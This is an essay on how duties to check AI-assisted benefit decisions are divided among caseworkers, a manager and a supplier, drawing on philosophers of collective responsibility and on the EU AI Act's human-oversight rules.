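Suppose Ben gives the claimant's file two minutes instead of six and approves the refusal without noticing the double-counted wages.

Each caseworker might owe only a share of the checking. On this view, Ben failed the claimant because her file was one of his 250, but colleagues who read their own files properly did not. If Ben had spent the full six minutes and still missed the mistake, nobody would have failed her, though she would have lost the same money. This arrangement is easy to follow, but it covers only the work that somebody has already divided up. If no share includes reporting faults to the supplier, nobody fails by leaving this one unreported.

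Alternatively, each of the four caseworkers might owe the claimant the whole check. Some debts work this way: the creditor can demand the full amount from any one of the debtors, and once one pays, the rest owe nothing more. If nobody checked her claim, all four caseworkers would have failed the claimant, and she could complain to any of them. But no caseworker can check all 1,000 claims, which would take 100 hours a week. Giving each person the whole duty makes sense for a task that one person can do quickly and that needs doing only once, such as telling the supplier about the wages or stopping the system when it starts refusing everyone. Anyone who knows of the fault and keeps quiet has then failed, even if three colleagues also knew.

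Or Ben might be the only person who owes the check, because the office put his name on the file, much as Goodin's beach authority appoints a lifeguard. In that case, he alone would have failed. For a single file, this gives much the same result as dividing the work into shares, but the result differs for tasks that nobody divides. If Dev's name is against the audit, the other three owe nothing towards it, however long he neglects it. The claimant knows whom to ask, but colleagues are excused too easily. Suppose Chloe passed Ben's desk, saw the September wages listed twice on his screen and said nothing because the file was not hers. Most people would think she had failed as well.

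Finally, the duty might belong to the office itself, and each member would then have to do their part in getting the office to fulfil it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins defends this view in *Group Duties* (2019). She argues that only groups with a procedure for making decisions as a group can have duties, and she calls these groups collectives. On her view, when a collective has a duty, each member must use their role with the aim of getting the collective to fulfil it.

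On Collins's account, the office failed the claimant, and whether its members also failed depends on what they did in their roles. Ben failed because he rushed the file. The manager failed if she gave him 300 files to check in ten hours, and Chloe failed if she saw the mistake and said nothing. A cleaner whose role has no bearing on refusals did not fail. Members' duties can therefore go beyond their assigned tasks. If six minutes is too short for a claim with three employers, Ben should tell the manager, and she should change the rota.

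Collins denies that looser groups have duties of their own. Strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble have no way of deciding anything together. Each has an individual duty to respond to what the others are doing so that somebody saves the swimmer, and sometimes a duty to help turn the crowd into an organised group. The same reasoning applies to faults that lie between the office and its software supplier, which have no joint procedure either. If such faults recurred, the manager and the supplier's engineers would have to create a joint procedure, perhaps by keeping a single list of faults and putting somebody in charge of it.

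Individualists would reject the claim that the office itself has a duty, but they could accept nearly everything Collins asks of its members. The more practical difficulty is that using one's role to aim for a good result has no obvious limit, since Ana could always stay another hour.

An office can combine these arrangements. It could divide the files among its members, assign the audit to Dev, and expect anyone who finds a fault to report it. The office as a whole would still be responsible for the result.

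### When Dev stops checking

Suppose Dev keeps coming to work but stops checking his 250 files, which contain five errors. He would have caught three of them. Ana would catch 4.5 on average, but reading his files would take her 25 hours, and she already spends 25 hours of her 40-hour week checking.

If Dev were ill, nobody would have failed in their duty. Three people would be able to check instead of four, and each person's fair share would be 33 hours and 20 minutes. It is harder to say what Ana owes if Dev could check but won't, because she has already done her part. Philosophers use the term "taking up the slack" for doing more than one's fair share because someone else won't do theirs.

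Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person's fair share does not grow when other people fail to do theirs. He is writing about beneficence, the duty to help people in need, which he sees as a project everybody shares. He thinks it would be unfair to make a person take on the shares of people who refuse, so she should not have to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Applied to the office, this means Ana owes 25 hours of checking when all four caseworkers take part, and still owes 25 when Dev stops.

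The view has an uncomfortable consequence in an emergency. Two children are drowning, two adults could each easily save one, and one of the adults walks away. If fair shares never grow, the other adult is permitted to rescue one child and leave the second to drown. Murphy suggests that somebody who did this would show an appalling lack of feeling, not that she would break the principle of beneficence. That criticism seems too weak, because the second child's parents would think that she had wronged their child, not just that she was cold.

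Anja Karnein defends a duty to take up the slack in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). In her view, fairness matters for how the people who must help divide the burden among themselves, but it does not reduce what they owe to the person in need. The adult who stays behind has a good complaint against the one who left, but she cannot hold it against the child. Zofia Stemplowska also argues, in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016), that people can have a duty to do more when others do less. One consideration in their favour is that somebody bears the burden of Dev's default whatever Ana does. If nobody reads his files, it falls on the three claimants a week in whose files he would have caught errors, and they had even less to do with his default than Ana did.

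David Miller takes a position between these in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He thinks that people who have done their fair share have no duty of justice to do more, and that responsibility for the rest stays with those who have not done theirs. People who have done their share may still have humanitarian reasons to help, but nobody may force them to act on those reasons. On this view, the manager could discipline Dev and ask Ana to read some of Dev's files, but could not discipline Ana for refusing.

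These philosophers mostly have in mind duties to the poor, or duties that no employer enforces, and the office differs in two ways that matter. First, saving the second child takes a few minutes, whereas reading Dev's files would take 25 hours a week for as long as he refused to do it. Even someone who agrees with Karnein can hold that the duty ends when the burden becomes too heavy. Second, the office owes the claimants a check, and Ana is only one of the people through whom it can provide one. The manager can order Dev back to work, replace him or hire temporary help. Karnein's argument is convincing about what the claimants are owed, but it supports a demand on the manager before it supports one on Ana.

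The office also has better options than giving Ana all of Dev's files. In the table, Dev checks nothing. Files are chosen at random in the first three rows, while the choice in the last two is based on the fact that 16 of the 20 errors are in the 250 claims with irregular wages.

| What happens after Dev stops | Extra hours of checking | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads his files | None | 10.5 |
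| Ana reads all of them | 25 for Ana | 15.0 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe divide them equally | 8 hours 20 minutes each | 14.0 |
| Ana reads only his irregular-wage claims | About 6 for Ana | 14.1 |
| Ana takes every irregular-wage claim in the office, and Ben and Chloe read 500 others | None | 16.0 |

The last option catches the most errors without anybody working longer. Murphy's principle would allow it, and probably require it, because it limits how much a person must give up but not how she uses what she gives. If Dev had kept working under the same arrangement, the office would have caught 16.8 errors a week, so his default lets 0.8 more errors a week reach claimants instead of three. Those figures depend on the office knowing which claims go wrong most often. If it doesn't, the loss is larger and the case for a few extra hours is stronger.

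Ana therefore doesn't owe the 25 hours. She does owe the manager a quick report when she finds out that nobody is reading Dev's files, and she should accept a change in which files she reads. If refusals that could make people lose their homes are due to go out that afternoon, she should probably stay and read those too, and the office should give her the time back. A standing duty to cover for Dev would be a mistake even if she were willing, because the manager would then have little reason to deal with him.

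### Where each member's duties come from

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all decide to help with Dev's files, two of them might read the same claim while nobody reads the next one. They could divide the files in several sensible ways, and until somebody with authority chooses one, it is not clear which files Ana is responsible for reading.

The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith treats this kind of problem as a reason for institutions to assign responsibility. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), he argues that a person can be responsible because an institution has fairly assigned responsibility to her, even if no one has worked out her exact moral contribution to a harm. He draws on John Rawls's account of how institutions distribute income and opportunities.

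Smith gives three conditions that support leaving the assignment to institutions. First, individuals acting alone may need knowledge or coordination they can't reasonably be expected to have, as Ana would if she had to guess which of Dev's files Ben had already read. Second, institutions may shape what people are able to do. The benefits office decides how much training Ben gets and whether his screen displays the payslips, so his 60% is partly a result of its decisions. Third, some values may be achievable only through institutions. For example, a conscientious caseworker who treats one claimant well still can't guarantee every claimant an appeal, which only the office can do.

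The conditions apply less dramatically to the office than to Smith's example of a drone that clears a room with a human team and kills somebody it has classified as a combatant, too quickly for the commander to intervene. Unlike the commander, Ben has six minutes and can read the payslips, but he and his colleagues still cannot coordinate 1,000 files by each following their own conscience.

Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people to account, including criminal liability, civil liability, damage to a career and public disapproval. One person need not face them all. For example, the company that designed a weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who used it might lose a promotion. In the office, the supplier could pay for the losses caused by the double-counting, the manager's annual review could cover her choice of rota, and Ben could have to retrain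 if he had rushed the file.

Smith decides which consequences are fair by adapting Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules without knowing what position they will hold. Someone who might turn out to be a junior officer deciding whether to launch a drone would want the designers and trainers to be accountable too, so that she would have equipment she could trust. Someone who might have to answer for that officer's choices would not let her escape all accountability. Smith gives an example of what happens when accountability doesn't extend to the designers. He has taught future officers to prevent war crimes, but he has also seen simulations with no civilians in them, which defence consultants use to study tactics and which help shape what the armed forces buy.

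Choosing rules from behind the veil works well for a rota or a complaints procedure, but it is less reliable for assigning blame. People behind the veil might accept a rule that damaged a blameless supervisor's career because it made everyone else more careful. Smith includes public disapproval among the consequences to be shared out, but disapproving of somebody is hard to separate from saying that they did wrong. The choice also depends on who is behind the veil. Smith describes positions within the system that produces and uses the weapons, and includes civilians through the values that the system must serve. An office should include the claimant directly. People who might turn out to be either Ben or the claimant would reject a rule that punished Ben for errors he could not see, as well as a rule that required nobody to correct those errors.

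Smith's account works best when an institution is willing to assign the responsibilities. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that when nobody seems to be to blame for a harm, the people involved take responsibility voluntarily. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system, which has proved more accurate than him, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The patient dies of the cancer.

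Lang and colleagues think the system's opacity makes it unclear who should anticipate its errors, explain its conclusions to patients, answer for harm afterwards, and prevent the same error from happening again. They would make the hospital and its staff responsible for explaining conclusions and answering for harm, and the developers and their companies responsible for anticipating errors and preventing repeats. They start partly from Kiener's proposal that someone volunteer to answer for a harm, but they divide the responsibility so that no individual has to bear all of it.

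Lang and colleagues describe taking responsibility as "forced supererogation", an idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires. Usually a person may decline such an act, but in a forced case declining is wrong, even though she would not deserve blame for it, and accepting is especially praiseworthy. Lang and colleagues think declining is wrong here because everyone involved adopted the system knowing that it would sometimes err in ways they could not explain.

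That argument fits some members of an organisation much better than others. The manager who bought the benefits system knew, or should have known, that nobody could explain its fraud-risk scores. Ben simply found the scores on his screen one day. He can tell a claimant what he did with her file, but it's hard to see why it would be wrong for him to refuse responsibility for a tool someone else chose. The proposal also assigns tasks to "the medical institution and its staff" without dividing them between the two, and an office with four caseworkers needs to settle that division most.

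Lang and colleagues say that the developers of an opaque system cannot promise that a misdiagnosis will never recur, because nobody can find out why the system made it. Developers can still use known errors to recalibrate the system and improve it gradually. The double-counted wages are easier to fix, because an engineer can find and change the rule that adds them up. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their approach suits other fields, though they think it may work where organisations have clear structures, as the benefits office does.

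Both proposals assume that somebody has noticed a task to assign. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, starts earlier, with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people who can discuss their problems together share a responsibility for finding those problems, bringing about the discussion and making sure that someone gets each task. This shared responsibility comes before individual duties rather than replacing them, because individuals can have clear tasks only if people have first worked out what needs doing.

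Buddeberg writes about society as a whole, especially injustices such as the poor pay and short contracts of people who label data for AI systems. But her point also applies to caseworkers who all leave it to a colleague to report the double-counted wages. Each of them should have asked who was going to report them. The same duty explains why Ana must at least speak up about Dev's files, even if Murphy is right that she doesn't have to read them.

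A duty that everyone shares can go undone, and experiments on people who monitor machines in pairs give some reason to expect this. Buddeberg partly addresses this problem by accepting that people's responsibility varies with their power to act. She also draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that people in different positions, including those who suffer from an injustice, have different things to contribute to correcting it. In the office, the manager can call a meeting and change the rota, caseworkers know which errors keep coming back, and claimants know how those errors affect them.

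A regular meeting would make the general duty specific. If the four caseworkers met for half an hour a week, they would lose two hours of checking time, in which they would have caught about 0.27 errors. The meeting is therefore worthwhile if it prevents one error every three or four weeks. Getting the supplier to stop counting wages twice would probably prevent enough errors to justify several months of meetings.

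### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support, while Ben's duty to read his files comes from his job. Under Article 26, as reproduced by the European Commission, the people assigned must be "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the office could not comply by leaving oversight to a department in general or to a second AI system.

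The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 26 or of Article 14, which covers the design of oversight. It weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent, so the office could not use the weaker training duty to justify giving fraud scores to someone who did not understand them.

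The amendments also postponed the oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are covered because they are regulated products or safety-related parts of them. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public benefits office that bought a model in 2028 could therefore have until August 2030 to meet the requirements, if the model first went on sale in 2027 and its design had not changed significantly. Claimants would benefit just as much from a competent check before then.

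The Act sets a minimum number of checkers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a list. Under Article 14, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must carry out the whole check, and neither can excuse a careless confirmation by pointing to the other. Either can also prevent action by declining to confirm, as under the one-objection rule for benefit claims.

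The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can do great harm. Under the Act's preamble, the two people may also include the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically. Such records would show who confirmed a match but, like the office's log of opened files, not how carefully they looked.

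Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise how the Act divides oversight between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. They also find that it lacks provisions on how an organisation should structure oversight and how long it should last. An office might therefore name four competent caseworkers but leave them unsure who reports a recurring fault. The requirement in Article 26 to give them the necessary support could be read as covering time and clear instructions, but the article does not specify this. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, which could settle some of these points.

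Corrêa and colleagues link oversight to fairness because naming human overseers makes it easier to hold somebody liable for an unfair result. That may help a claimant who needs compensation, but it could also make Ben the easiest person to pursue. The Act doesn't settle who must pay the claimant, and Buddeberg notes that the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. National law on public bodies and employers will often decide this instead.

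If Dev stopped checking, Article 26 would not oblige Ana to read his 250 files. The office would have to find another competent person to oversee those decisions and give them the support they need.
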